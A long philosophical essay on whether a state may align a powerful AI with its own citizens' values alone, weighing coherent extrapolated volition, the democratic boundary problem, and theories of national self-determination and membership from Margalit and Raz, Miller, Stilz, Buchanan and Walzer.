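# National self-determination and duties to compatriots as reasons for limiting whose values an AI serves

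## The question of whose values count, and why nations claim a special answer

Self-determination is a group's control over its own political affairs, free from rule by outsiders. Nationalists claim it for nations, and they usually add that members of a nation have duties to one another that they do not have to the rest of the world. Philosophers have debated both ideas mainly in relation to secession, immigration and the distribution of wealth. Both ideas now also matter for artificial intelligence, because somebody has to decide whose values a powerful AI system will serve, and a government may well choose those of its own people.

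Suppose a state builds a very capable AI. Its government does not trust itself or a company to write the AI's goals, so it tries to work out what its citizens would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer, and sets the AI to pursue that. It does not consider what foreigners would want on reflection, although the AI may affect them greatly. Is the state governing itself, or is it taking power over people who had no say?

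The full version is hypothetical, but governments already pursue "sovereign AI", which a state builds or controls to depend less on foreign systems and, in some programmes, to reflect national values. *Living constitutions* (2026) sets out a procedure for drafting the "constitution" of such a model, a document of norms that developers use in training it. According to the paper, the national setting has "a democratic legitimacy that commercially developed AI cannot claim". Citizens can plausibly give a public project a mandate that customers do not give a company, but this leaves open whether the mandate covers effects on anyone else.

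Better technical methods will not settle whose values an AI should serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical part (how to get values into a system reliably) and a normative part (which values, and who has the right to choose them). *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) counts writing a constitution for a model, and training it on people's ratings of its answers, as technical methods. Either experts or voters could choose the principles in a constitution, and the voters could come from one country or from every country.

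An AI system could also match the values of a nation's citizens perfectly and still lack authority over others. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes whether a system's objectives are right from who has the right to set and enforce them. The essay uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, meaning that the people who live under a power accept it as justified. Most of the philosophers in this debate ask whether people *ought* to accept it. That is harder to establish, but a nation needs to establish it to answer critics abroad.

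### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Deciding democratically whose values count requires first settling who gets to vote. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, states this boundary problem as the question of who should be entitled to take part in which democratic decision. The question commonly arises over foreign residents and citizens living abroad. A vote cannot settle it, because the voters must already have been chosen. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that holding an earlier vote to choose them would raise the same question again.

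Northern Ireland shows how much can depend on whose votes are counted. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, supposes that a referendum in Northern Ireland, or in the United Kingdom as a whole, would uphold the existing border. An Irish nationalist would still object, because she thinks the border itself is gerrymandered. She and her Unionist neighbour may both be sincere democrats, but they disagree about whose majority counts, and another vote would not settle that.

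The same case separates three things that ordinary speech lumps together:

- A **nation** is a group whose members see themselves as sharing a history, a public culture and usually a homeland, and who claim some form of self-government.
- A **state** is the set of institutions that make and enforce law in a territory.
- A **citizenry** is the body of people who hold legal membership of a state.

An Irish nationalist in Belfast lives under the British state but considers herself part of the Irish nation. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 confirms her right to hold both British and Irish citizenship. An AI built on the values of either state's citizens could therefore include hers, while one built on the values of "the Irish nation" would draw on a group that matches neither state's list of citizens. A government that says its AI reflects the nation's values has usually not distinguished the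 nation from the state's citizens. It can identify its citizens from a register, but no comparable register exists for the members of a nation.

A vote cannot fix the boundary, but another criterion might. Some theorists would include everyone a decision affects, others everyone it binds or coerces, and others those who share a national identity. Each proposal has drawbacks. *Self-determination and the all-affected principle*, for instance, argues that giving all affected people a say does little to realize self-determination and damages it as a moral ideal.

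Miller, a liberal nationalist, thinks the usual debate is too narrow. He separates three variables: the constituency (who decides), the domain (where and to whom the decision applies) and the scope (which issues are on the agenda). In his ideal case the three match, and a group of people decides for the area that they and only they inhabit, on issues that are properly theirs. Where they do not match, one can expand the constituency or narrow the domain or scope.

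Arrhenius gives an example of what happens otherwise, in which the United States government plans an atmospheric nuclear test. It can hold the test in Nevada, where the fallout will kill and injure Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind will carry the fallout to Mexicans. It holds a referendum, and American voters choose the border. Almost nobody will think this procedure was faultless, as it would be if existing states simply were the right units of democracy. The fault, in Miller's terms, is that the domain extended across the border while the constituency included only Americans.

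For AI, this suggests asking whom a system affects before asking whose values should guide it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) takes a similar view from an engineering perspective, proposing that the will of all humanity is perhaps the right target for systems that affect the future of all humans. That description might fit a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but it does not fit a tax-advice model for one country's residents.

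### Coherent extrapolated volition, and the base it starts from

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gave the best-known form of the idea of acting on what people would want on reflection, as a goal for a superintelligence. He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's *volition*, as distinct from his decision, because Fred would have chosen it had he known the facts.

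Yudkowsky also considers problems other than missing facts. People reason too quickly, and they have desires they wish they did not have. He leaves Fred's plan to kill Steve out of Fred's volition if it comes from a hatred Fred disowns and would horrify him once the hatred faded. People also change their minds by living and arguing with one another. So coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought better, were more the people they wished to be and had developed further together.

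The word "coherent" matters because the system acts only where these idealized wishes agree. That is different from majority rule. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He also wanted blocking something to take less agreement than making it happen. (He had second thoughts in the same essay about whether such rules belong in the starting design, so they are best read as a sketch.)

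Yudkowsky's argument does not support a government that merely claims to know what its citizens would want on reflection. He thinks humans should not extrapolate one another's volition much beyond the point where the other person would readily agree, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He hoped that a superintelligence could extrapolate volition more reliably than people can.

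Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal includes all living humans. Arbital's later reference page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses the term *extrapolation base* for the people whose wishes go into the process. It also starts from all existing humans, mainly for fairness and to avoid a fight over control. A humanity-wide base includes every living human, while a citizens-only base is limited to the citizens of a single state. Yudkowsky remarked that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", recognizing that no choice of base is neutral.

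If a state kept the rest of the design but replaced the humanity-wide base with its own citizens, the most obvious change would be in who can block a plan. For a state with 5% of the world's population, a strong and settled objection from the other 95% would stop almost any plan under a humanity-wide base. Under a citizens-only base, that objection would count only if the citizens, once idealized, cared about it.

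Citizens might care a great deal about the welfare of foreigners left out of the base, and might be more generous if they had thought harder. Foreigners would then be treated well without having a say in how. Writing about ordinary democracy, Miller borrows from the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra to distinguish a claim to just treatment by another group from a claim to take part in its decisions. A defender of the citizens-only base can use that distinction to argue that foreigners are owed fair treatment and nothing more. A critic will ask who guarantees that treatment once the system is running.

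A citizens-only base would also affect how people's views develop. If their wishes mature through imagined contact with one another, that contact would be limited to compatriots unless the designers deliberately simulated foreigners too. Since Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point that could rewrite itself, the citizens might choose to admit everyone, but foreigners would have no say in that choice.

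CEV is not current engineering practice. Arbital's page calls it far too difficult a goal for a first attempt at advanced AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint. CEV is still useful for judging the national case because it assumes the conditions most favorable to the state, with no propaganda, no ignorance, and no leader substituting his own wishes for the public's. If the citizens-only project is objectionable even then, the objection is to the choice of whose values to extrapolate.

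### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A defender of the national project will probably say that a people may look after its own affairs. This can mean at least three things: that a community may govern itself, that it may choose its own members, or that its members may favour one another over outsiders.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* points out that a patriot may love his country, put its interests ahead of other countries' and still think that foreigners would govern it best. People can also govern themselves without any special national bond. According to *Defining the demos*, any group of individuals may regulate their affairs together for mutual benefit, provided they do not burden outsiders, and who belongs to the group is arbitrary from a democratic point of view. A believer in open borders can want the residents of each country to make its laws while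 denying that they may keep newcomers out. Someone who thinks a state may refuse a stranger entry can still hold that the stranger's hunger counts as much as a citizen's when the state spends its aid budget.

The case for a citizens-only AI relies on all three claims. Self-government is supposed to explain why citizens set the goals, control of membership why the list stops at citizens and leaves out foreigners who have lived in the country for thirty years, and partiality why the system may put its own people first. One claim can fail without the others failing. A government could concede that every human being matters equally and still insist that only citizens choose the goals. Conversely, a humanity-wide base might justify a world in which each country governs itself and looks after its own people, if most people turned out to want that.

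Liberal nationalists such as Miller, Yael Tamir and Will Kymlicka hold that national identity and national self-government matter morally, within limits set by individual rights. Some of them add that a liberal welfare state needs a shared nationality to sustain trust among its citizens. Communitarians think that moral and political standards depend in part on the shared understandings of particular communities. Alasdair MacIntyre's 1984 case for patriotism as a virtue is a standard reference. Cosmopolitans hold that every person is an equal unit of moral concern, whatever their nation or state. They can still accept some favouritism. Kok-Chor Tan, for example, allows people to favour compatriots within background conditions secured by global justice.

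A view close to the communitarian one appears in AI research. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the CEV of humankind as a useful framing for alignment, because it implies that humanity's moral disagreements all come from misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that people's better selves would reject. The paper argues that people instead keep their own culture's morality "in all its contingent and particular detail". This is a real problem for basing an AI's values on all of humanity, but it is hard to see how it supports basing them on one nation, since most states contain several cultures. *Sovereign AI* (2025) notes that any definition of sovereign AI in India has to account for the country's federal structure and plural society. If deep moral disagreement makes extrapolation unworkable for humanity, it probably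 causes problems for extrapolation within India too.

### How far anyone has addressed the case

No published work of political philosophy appears to discuss at length the idea of counting only citizens' values. Gabriel comes fairly close. He mentions aligning AI with the best scheme of values "on a society-wide or global basis", and he looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. *Sovereign AI* asks whose values such systems embed and with what democratic legitimacy.

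Internet forum discussions are closer to this subject but less developed. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a LessWrong post, compares extrapolating the volition of all humankind with extrapolating that of a subset. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* contains a debate about whether the American or the Chinese government would do better with a superintelligence. Neither answer would by itself show that either country is entitled to decide for the other.

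*Aligned to whom?*, from the companion site to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the question of whose values an AI should serve moot for now, since nobody can get any particular goals into an AI. That is a good reason to work on other problems first, but a weaker reason to leave the question alone, because sovereign AI projects already claim national legitimacy for the values in their models. At present, any verdict on the citizens-only case has to be inferred from arguments about nations and arguments about AI that were mostly made about something else.

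## Why national self-government is thought valuable

International law recognizes a right of self-determination. Article 1 of the UN Charter refers to the "self-determination of peoples", and under the two international human rights covenants of 1966 all peoples may freely determine their political status and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. Stilz (2015) points out in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* that this leaves many questions open, including what makes a group a people, whether it must govern itself democratically, and whether minorities inside a state qualify. The right applies most clearly to colonies, where it worked as a legal entitlement to independence.

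Philosophers justify a right to self-government in different ways, and the justification affects who holds it. If the right is meant to protect a culture, a nation without a state has a claim to it. A state containing several nations may also have a claim if the purpose is to protect citizens' relationship with their institutions.

### Groups that shape their members' lives

Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, made an early contribution to the revival of liberal nationalism in the 1990s. They do not start by defining a nation. They ask what a group must be like for self-government to benefit its members, and compare nations with groups that plainly have no claim to it, such as people who read fiction or supporters of Tottenham Football Club. They arrive at six features:

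- The group has a common culture that covers many important parts of life, such as work, family, leisure and custom.
- People who grow up in the group absorb this culture, which shapes their tastes and the options open to them.
- Belonging depends partly on recognition by other members.
- Membership is one of the main facts by which people identify themselves and each other.
- Nobody has to earn membership. It takes some effort to be a good Irishman, but none to be an Irishman.
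- The group is too large for everyone to know everyone else, so members recognize one another through symbols, ceremonies and manners.

Margalit and Raz call a group with these features an *encompassing group*. Nations usually qualify, but so do many tribes and some religious groups and social classes. They accept that they have cast the net wide, because the features only explain why self-government might matter to a group and do not by themselves give it a right. Their argument for the right runs roughly as follows:

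1. People live well by pursuing worthwhile goals and relationships, which they find in a culture. Their self-respect also depends partly on how others regard the groups they belong to.
2. Members of an encompassing group therefore have a strong interest in its prosperity and in others' respect for it.
3. In the world as it is, groups without self-government often suffer persecution, contempt or neglect.
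4. Members are best placed to judge whether their group needs independence, and no international body can reliably make and enforce that judgment for them.
5. So an encompassing group that forms a substantial majority in a territory has a right to decide whether the territory becomes a state.

Margalit and Raz value national self-government instrumentally, for what it does for people. They accept that a group can have interests of its own, but they think these matter morally only through their value to individuals. For example, an American moon landing may raise the world's admiration for the United States without benefiting Americans. They also say that a history of persecution is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify self-government, because a majority can harm a minority through indifference alone, and independence can leave a persecuted people worse off.

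The right they defend determines who decides, so a group can decide badly and still bind others. They therefore attach conditions to it. The wish for a state must be deep, lasting and shared by an overwhelming majority, because independence is hard to reverse. The group must want independence for the sake of its prosperity and self-respect, which rules out Katanga seceding from the Congo to keep control of its uranium mines. The new state must be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights. Finally, someone must take measures to prevent serious damage to other countries, perhaps through free-trade agreements, access to ports and air routes, or demilitarized zones. Some foreign interests get no such protection. For example, the English may prefer to belong to Great Britain, but this gives them no veto over Scottish independence.

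Premise 4 gives weaker support than it may seem to. Margalit and Raz say an impartial tribunal would be far better than letting groups judge their own cause, and they leave the decision to the group only because no such tribunal can enforce its rulings. If one could, much of their case for letting the group decide would disappear. They also deny the right to self-determination to any group that is a minority everywhere, even if its members would gain from self-government, because its independence would create a new minority problem as large as the one it solved.

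### Whether self-rule is good in itself

Many people think this account misses something, because a nation that governs itself seems to have achieved something worthwhile even if a foreign administration would have run the schools just as well. Margalit and Raz consider the most promising argument they can find for that view. According to this argument, membership in an encompassing group is an important part of who a person is, and living well requires expressing it by taking part in the group's public life. Public life includes politics, so the group needs a political dimension of its own, which makes self-government valuable in itself.

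They accept most of the premises and reject the conclusion. People do need to express their membership in public, but they can do so through festivals, literature or clubs, and outside moral emergencies such as the rise of Nazism nobody is obliged to be political. Those who do want to fight for their group in politics can do it in a state they share with other groups. Prejudice sometimes makes that impossible, but this is an instrumental reason for separating. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the argument's conclusion as their own view, although they state it in order to reject it.)

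Christopher Wellman argues that outside interference with a group's decisions reduces the autonomy of the individuals who take part in them. Allen Buchanan replies that a person who votes is not self-governing, because the majority governs her. That seems right about any single voter, who can lose every vote of her life, but she may still have reason to prefer being outvoted by her neighbours to being overruled by a foreign governor.

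Wellman and Andrew Altman also appeal to respect. They say that refusing self-government to a group that is able and willing to govern itself insults its members. This explains well why colonial rule was wrong, since colonizers commonly treated their subjects as unfit to govern. It is less persuasive about Scotland, because Scots vote and hold office in the United Kingdom on the same terms as everyone else, and refusing them independence need not imply that they could not run a state.

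### A right to a culture, with or without a state

Yael Tamir, in *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), treats national self-determination as mainly a cultural claim. She argues that people have a deep interest in living within the culture they identify with, and that a culture survives only if its members have a public space and institutions in which to practise it together. They are therefore entitled to such institutions, but not necessarily to a state of their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, control over the relevant cultural institutions may be enough for a national minority whose aims are mostly cultural.

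Chaim Gans goes further and would limit the right to forms short of statehood in every case. *National Self-Determination: A Sub- and Inter-State Conception* describes the right as a package of privileges that each national group should have in its main homeland, normally inside an existing state. In his view, a majority nation has no more of this right than a minority nation living in its own homeland. He contrasts both with groups that live outside their homeland, as most immigrants do.

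The cultural argument can apply to groups that Margalit and Raz leave without a right to self-determination, but it justifies less extensive powers. It can support a claim to schools, broadcasting or an official language, but control of an army or a central bank is much harder to justify this way, unless the culture would be unsafe without them. Defenders of full statehood usually also need a premise about what political institutions require of the people who live under them.

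### Miller's case for the nation-state

David Miller supplies that premise. Miller (1995), in *On Nationality*, defends the nation as serving social justice, democracy and the protection of culture, and finds strong reasons to make the borders of states and nations coincide wherever possible. Where they cannot coincide, he accepts self-determination short of sovereignty. He also holds that co-nationals have special duties to one another, but his case for self-government can be stated without them:

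1. Democracy works only if people accept decisions they voted against, and a welfare state works only if the better-off put up with paying for others.
2. People do these things reliably only when they trust one another and feel some solidarity.
3. In a society of millions of strangers, a shared national identity is what creates enough trust and solidarity.
4. So there is good reason for the citizens of a state to share a nationality, and for a nation to have political institutions of its own.

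The cultural part of the case for national self-government is closer to Tamir's argument. In *The Coherence of Liberal Nationalism* (2020), Miller describes a common liberal nationalist idea that a national culture gives people a range of ways of life to choose from. On this view, those options survive only if a state is willing and able to promote the culture.

National self-government is also valued as a form of collective autonomy. Self-determination needs an agent, and Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, thinks a nation is a plausible candidate because its members can see what is done in their name as partly their own doing. Legal sovereignty is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state that depends on a powerful neighbour for its subsistence and has to do what the neighbour wants. Elections are not enough either. If a religious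 majority votes to discriminate severely against a religious minority, the minority cannot regard the result as an expression of any shared will. On this view, self-determination comes in degrees, and a nation can ask for no more than an adequate amount of it.

### Does a shared nationality produce trust?

The trust argument is the part of Miller's case that evidence can support or undermine. Some liberal nationalists say that a liberal society cannot be stable without a shared national identity, while others make the weaker claim that such an identity is highly conducive to trust and solidarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the evidence so far "mixed", citing among other work a 2014 article by Miller and Ali and a 2020 chapter in which Nils Holtug challenges the argument. Mixed results count against the stronger claim, but the weaker one could still be true, because a shared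 identity might support trust in some countries or in some forms and not in others.

It is also unclear what measures of "national identity" capture. According to the same encyclopedia entry, psychologists find that people who identify with their nation differ considerably in how proud they are of it, which features they value, and whether they endorse its direction or want it to change. Two people may report equally strong attachment while one is proud of the public health service and the other of military victories. There is no obvious reason to expect them to agree about taxes. A study that puts them in the same category could easily find no effect even if one kind of identity matters a great deal.

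A positive correlation between citizens' attachment to their country and their trust in compatriots would not settle the matter either. Attachment might produce trust, but people might also become attached to a country because its institutions work and its inhabitants have treated them decently. Miller's claim is also about whole societies, so comparing more and less patriotic individuals in one country tests it only indirectly. Ideally, a study would track trust as a shared identity weakens while the institutions stay the same, but this is hard to observe.

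For now, premise 3 is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis, so the parts of Miller's case about social justice and democracy depend on it being true. If trust is what justifies drawing political boundaries around a nation, then a people whose members distrust each other would have a weaker claim to its own state, and a multinational state whose citizens trust each other would have a stronger claim to stay together.

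### Minorities inside the nation

Even if a shared national identity produces trust, some citizens may not share it. Every national identity favours some traits of language, religion or historical memory over others, and critics say that people who lack the favoured traits will feel like second-class citizens even under laws that treat everybody alike. Miller takes this objection more seriously than the complaint that all liberals must be cosmopolitans.

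One remedy is to define national identity only by political values such as free speech and the rule of law. Miller doubts that this would work. Most people's sense of nationality includes much history and culture, so the majority might not recognize this identity as theirs. These political values hardly differ between liberal countries, and religious conservatives may find a vague cultural identity easier to accept than a firm commitment to liberal views about gender.

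His own answer is that national identities have many strands and keep changing. A person can reject the national religion, or find the national sport boring, and still belong. New arrivals and younger generations can renegotiate what the identity means, provided everyone can join the argument on equal terms. Compromise is sometimes possible even over symbols. South Africa's post-1994 flag combines the colours of the African National Congress with those associated with the Dutch and British settlers. Its anthem combines an Afrikaans anthem with a Xhosa hymn and uses five languages.

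Other questions allow no such compromise. A country either keeps its monarchy or becomes a republic, for example, and Miller accepts that the majority must then prevail. He concedes that the losers may say they no longer recognize their country, so his reply reduces the problem of exclusion but does not remove it.

History makes the difficulty greater. Miller, in *Comments on Bernard Yack, Nationalism and the Moral Psychology of Community*, argues that members of a nation must broadly agree about its defining events, though these reference points can change over time. On his account, being fully American requires thinking the Revolution was justified. Someone who sees it mainly as a civil war between rival American factions is free to say so, but to that extent gives up the national identity. Yet many Black Americans fought on the loyalist side, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy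 observes, and the story of an all-American rising against the British does not serve their descendants well. A person whose ancestors had good reason to fight for the other side could fail Miller's test for membership by remembering accurately. Liberal nationalists can reply that the story needs recasting, but until that happens, the people it leaves out are at a disadvantage.

### Yack's attack on the ideal itself

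Bernard Yack, a more sympathetic critic, accepts that national communities are valuable and that loyalty to them is reasonable, but rejects national self-determination as a political ideal. He defines a *nation* as a group that shares a cultural heritage and a *people* as everyone subject to a state's authority. Popular sovereignty gives the final say to the people living in a territory, while national self-determination requires borders to follow the nation. Because members of different nations live mixed together and remember the same places as their own, Yack thinks that no one can consistently start from both principles, and that trying to do so invites conflict over land.

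Miller replies partly that nations are rarely mixed thoroughly, except where a conqueror deliberately moved populations. More commonly, two nations each occupy a large area, with a mixed borderland between them. He can think of only one dispute, between Israelis and Palestinians, in which rival groups each claim the whole territory. He also argues that shared memory causes less trouble than Yack suggests. British, French and German visitors all commemorate the First World War at Mons without doubting that the city belongs to Belgium.

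On the conflict of principle, he cites the reunification of Germany and the division of Czechoslovakia. A people that votes to reconstitute itself within different borders seems to be exercising its sovereignty. He adds that popular sovereignty requires real democratic control, which works best among people who trust each other, so the two ideals may even support one another.

These replies show that the ideals need not conflict, but they help less when people disagree about whose vote counts. If the whole population of a state agrees to divide it, every group that could claim the authority to decide supports the same outcome. But when one region wants to leave and the rest of the country objects, both sides can claim popular sovereignty, as the Irish nationalist and her Unionist neighbour do. Miller's argument about trust might favour one border over the other, but that would depend on the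 evidence about trust, which is mixed.

### Citizens who can accept the institutions that rule them

Stilz tries to explain the value of self-determination without relying on nations. She begins with colonialism, where most people's convictions are firmest, and asks why it had to end. The simplest answer is that colonial governments treated their subjects terribly, as Leopold II's regime did in the Congo. But by that answer, the colonized would have had no complaint if any of the late colonial reformers who tried to make imperial rule humane had succeeded.

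Another answer is that colonized people had no vote. Stilz tests this with an imaginary case in which France overthrows Qaddafi in 2011, annexes Libya, governs it justly and gives Libyans the same political rights as other French citizens. She thinks the Libyans would still be wronged, even if France had first held a referendum across both countries and won it with French votes. Ireland was in a similar position, since it elected members to the parliament in London from 1801 until independence. Miller notes that Irish constituencies held 105 of 707 seats in 1918, and that being outnumbered in parliament cannot be the whole grievance, since any region of England was outnumbered too.

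Stilz concludes that people have an interest in their institutions as "makers" as well as "takers". Her argument has the following structure:

1. A state exists through its citizens' cooperation, as they obey its laws, pay taxes, vote and work with its officials.
2. It is valuable for citizens to be able to see this cooperation as a shared project of their own, and bad for them to experience it as something an alien power forces on them.
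3. They can see it as their own only if the state protects their basic rights and most of them actually affirm governing together.
4. So if a territorially concentrated group persistently cannot affirm its state, and could run minimally just institutions that its members would affirm, there is a reason to give it more self-government, though other considerations can outweigh that reason.

Stilz thinks most citizens, even those who rarely vote, would mind if an equally good foreign state took over their own, much as she would mind if another university absorbed hers on identical terms of employment. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a state with his relationship to a life insurance company, and someone with that attitude would not mind the takeover. Stilz grants that if most people were like Einstein, the objection to well-run imperial rule would be much weaker.

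For Stilz, a people is a group whose members willingly cooperate in political institutions. They need not share a culture, so Belgium, India and Canada can each contain a single people. Her account can therefore give a right of self-determination to a body of citizens, whereas Miller's does so only to the extent that they also form a nation. Her account also allows a conquest to become legitimate. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893 and the United States then annexed the islands, but more than nine in ten voters later approved statehood. Stilz thinks any claim to restore independence had lapsed by then.

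Affirmation counts only if people are free to withhold it. If a group's leaders would terrorize or indoctrinate its members, she gives priority to protecting basic rights and would allow a temporary administration, ideally an international one. She does not require everyone's consent. Socialists scattered across a country, for example, cannot opt out of its government, because they could not form a workable territory and because everyone has a duty to support some reasonably just state.

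She distinguishes two kinds of alienation. A group with a history of oppression may reasonably be unable to identify with a state that now treats it well, just as the wife of a reformed alcoholic may reasonably want to leave him. In Scotland or Quebec, the alienation comes more from having different political priorities, and the claim to independence is weaker. The larger state might then offer devolution instead, or ask the departing group to bear more of the costs.

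Miller objects that Stilz's account turns self-determination into a matter of will. He argues that accounts like hers must either rely on cultural identity or let a group claim its own institutions because it no longer wants the present ones. Her earlier work avoided this by reserving the right for peoples that states had already formed, but Miller thought that arbitrary, since Scots and Catalans have plenty of practice in working together. Stilz answers that the duty to support a just state need not be a duty to support one state in particular. This seems a fair reply about conscientious groups, but it is less reassuring about a rich region that becomes alienated because it is tired of subsidizing a poor one. Margalit and Raz would deny such a region the right because of its motive, as they do with Katanga, whereas Stilz can deny it only because of the harm to everyone else.

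One way to tighten the account is to rely less on how people feel. *Justifying Self-Determination* proposes treating alienation as a fact about a group's position, in which the way others define or place the group politically harms its members' civic standing. That would exclude the rich region, but it might also exclude the Scots. *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021) objects that Stilz is inconsistent in giving considerable weight to people's unwillingness to share institutions with certain others when they want to secede, but very little when they object to newcomers.

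### Secession as a remedy for injustice

Buchanan thinks all these accounts make it too easy to break up a state. In his view, a state is legitimate if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights by means that respect them. He holds that no group has a right to leave a legitimate state without that state's agreement. He sees secession as a remedy for serious wrongs, and Miller lists the three that Buchanan accepts: large-scale and persistent violations of basic rights, the unjust seizure of a legitimate state's territory, and persistent breaches of an agreement that gave a region autonomy.

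Buchanan considers extending the right to secede to groups that always lose votes on fundamental questions of value, and to groups from whom the state systematically takes resources for others. He allows that they may have a moral right to try to secede, but he does not want international law to recognize it, because states do not agree on a standard of distributive justice and neither the majority nor the minority can be trusted to say which questions are fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that secession rarely produces a state that all its inhabitants want. It usually leaves a minority within the seceding minority, along with disputes over the border, the assets and who may vote. *The Paradoxes of National Self-Determination* concludes that the main arguments for a general right of nations to secede unilaterally, often invoked for Quebec, are too simple for the cases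 they are meant to settle.

Stilz objects that a view based only on basic rights could justify a colonial government that behaved well enough. Buchanan denies legitimacy to a state that came into being by destroying a *legitimate* state, but many precolonial societies were not states of the kind he describes, and he does not apply this rule to events before 1945. A committed follower of Buchanan could accept that benevolent colonialism is permissible, but few people will, and the objection seems to me a strong one against his account of why self-determination matters.

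The objection is weaker against Buchanan's proposals for international law, where his view and Stilz's are closer than they first appear. Stilz told Morales-Gálvez (2021), in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, that she does not want international law to recognize a right of unilateral secession either. Where a bare majority in a region favours independence and many of its inhabitants do not, she usually prefers a federal arrangement, and she would override even a good claim to independence if it would lead to civil war. Beyond Buchanan's three grounds, she wants a qualified legal right to internal autonomy for alienated minorities, with international penalties for governments that persistently refuse it without good reason.

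## Whether a community may choose its own members

When a region secedes, a state loses many members at once. Membership also changes more gradually, as governments admit some immigrants and refuse others. Most governments assume they may do this largely as they please. Communitarians defend that assumption by pointing to the common life a community has built and wants to keep. Christopher Wellman, a liberal, appeals instead to freedom of association, which lets people choose whom to marry and which church to join.

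### Walzer on membership

In Chapter 2 of *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer criticizes theories of justice for assuming a fixed population and starting with how to divide goods among its members. John Rawls, for example, asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. According to *Who Is a Member?*, a set of Pomona College course notes on Walzer, nobody can ask what these people would choose until we know who the members are. Walzer thinks membership is itself a good, and the first one a community distributes, because access to most of the others depends on it.

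Walzer argues that the existing members decide whom to admit, guided by what membership means to them and by what they owe to strangers. He compares countries with neighbourhoods, clubs and families to work out how much freedom the members have in deciding.

Anyone who can pay the rent may move into a neighbourhood, and the residents may be unfriendly but cannot refuse. Walzer thinks countries could not work like this, because neighbourhoods can be open only while the state around them is closed. If states stopped controlling their borders, he predicts, local communities would start controlling theirs, and the result would be "a thousand petty fortresses". This is a guess about behaviour, and free movement within the European Union has not led its towns to close themselves off (though the Union does control its outer border). Even if the guess is right, it shows only that people will insist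 on closure at some level, not that the national level is the right one.

Clubs are a better match for states, since their members set the rules of admission and no outsider has a right to get in. But a club may not stop people leaving, and Walzer says the same of states. States also resemble families, whose members, unlike those of a club, feel bound to people they never chose. Many states give priority to the relatives of citizens, and some take in people they regard as national kin, as Greece did with more than a million refugees from Turkey in the 1920s.

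Unlike clubs and families, states also control territory. Walzer concludes that a new state must accept the people who already live in its territory, even if its majority considers them foreign. That would rule out Idi Amin's expulsion of Uganda's Asians in 1972.

Within such limits, Walzer sees control over admission as central to self-determination. Without it, he argues, there could be no "communities of character", meaning stable, lasting associations whose members have a special commitment to one another and a sense of their common life.

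The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immigration* (2010) collects several doubts about limiting immigration to preserve a culture. People tend to exaggerate how distinctive their culture is and to underestimate how much it would change without any immigration. An interest in keeping a culture doesn't establish a right to keep it, and outsiders may have weightier interests in coming. The argument also applies only to newcomers who would change the culture. It might justify limiting immigration to the United States from Mexico, but it gives no reason to turn away all Mexicans, let alone all Canadians.

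### What Walzer's community owes to strangers

Walzer accepts a duty of mutual aid between people who share no community. One must help a stranger in urgent need if the risk and burden of helping are fairly low. A rich country can often meet this duty by sending money or food. But some people need a country to live in, and Walzer thinks a state owes particular consideration to people it helped turn into refugees, as the United States did in Vietnam. He also thinks a thinly populated country may have to give up either its spare land or its ethnic uniformity. His example is Australia under its former policy of admitting only white settlers.

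Walzer gives two reasons for letting asylum seekers stay once they have reached the border. Expelling them would mean using force against desperate people, and their numbers are usually small. The second reason fails when the numbers are large, and Walzer then lets the community restrict how many it admits. He does not say how large a burden the community must bear before it may do so. The citizens who would bear that burden also judge whether it is too great, so they have a motive to decide that it is.

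Walzer's other limit concerns people who live and work in a country without belonging to it. His example is the guest workers whom countries such as West Germany and Switzerland recruited after the Second World War. They paid taxes and obeyed the law, but they could not vote and might have to leave if they lost their jobs. Walzer calls this a form of tyranny and compares the workers with the metics of ancient Athens, resident foreigners who had no path to citizenship. He argues that a democracy may decline to bring in foreign workers, but if it brings them in to stay, it must offer them citizenship.

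This limit is hard to derive from the rest of Walzer's theory. He generally holds that a community's own understanding of a good determines how it should be distributed. Many West Germans in the 1970s understood their country as one that did not take immigrants, and saw guest workers as temporary by definition. If Walzer is right that they were acting tyrannically, at least one standard for membership holds whether or not the members recognize it. He seems to be right about guest workers, but his position requires him to give up some of his communitarianism.

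### MacIntyre and the local origin of morality

Walzer largely assumes that a distinctive common life is worth protecting. MacIntyre's *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984) offers a deeper reason, although it is about loyalty and does not discuss border control. He defines patriotism as a loyalty to one's own nation that only its members can have. During the First World War, the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that France deserved support because it stood for civilization. MacIntyre says that supporting France for this reason is not patriotism, since a Brazilian could do the same.

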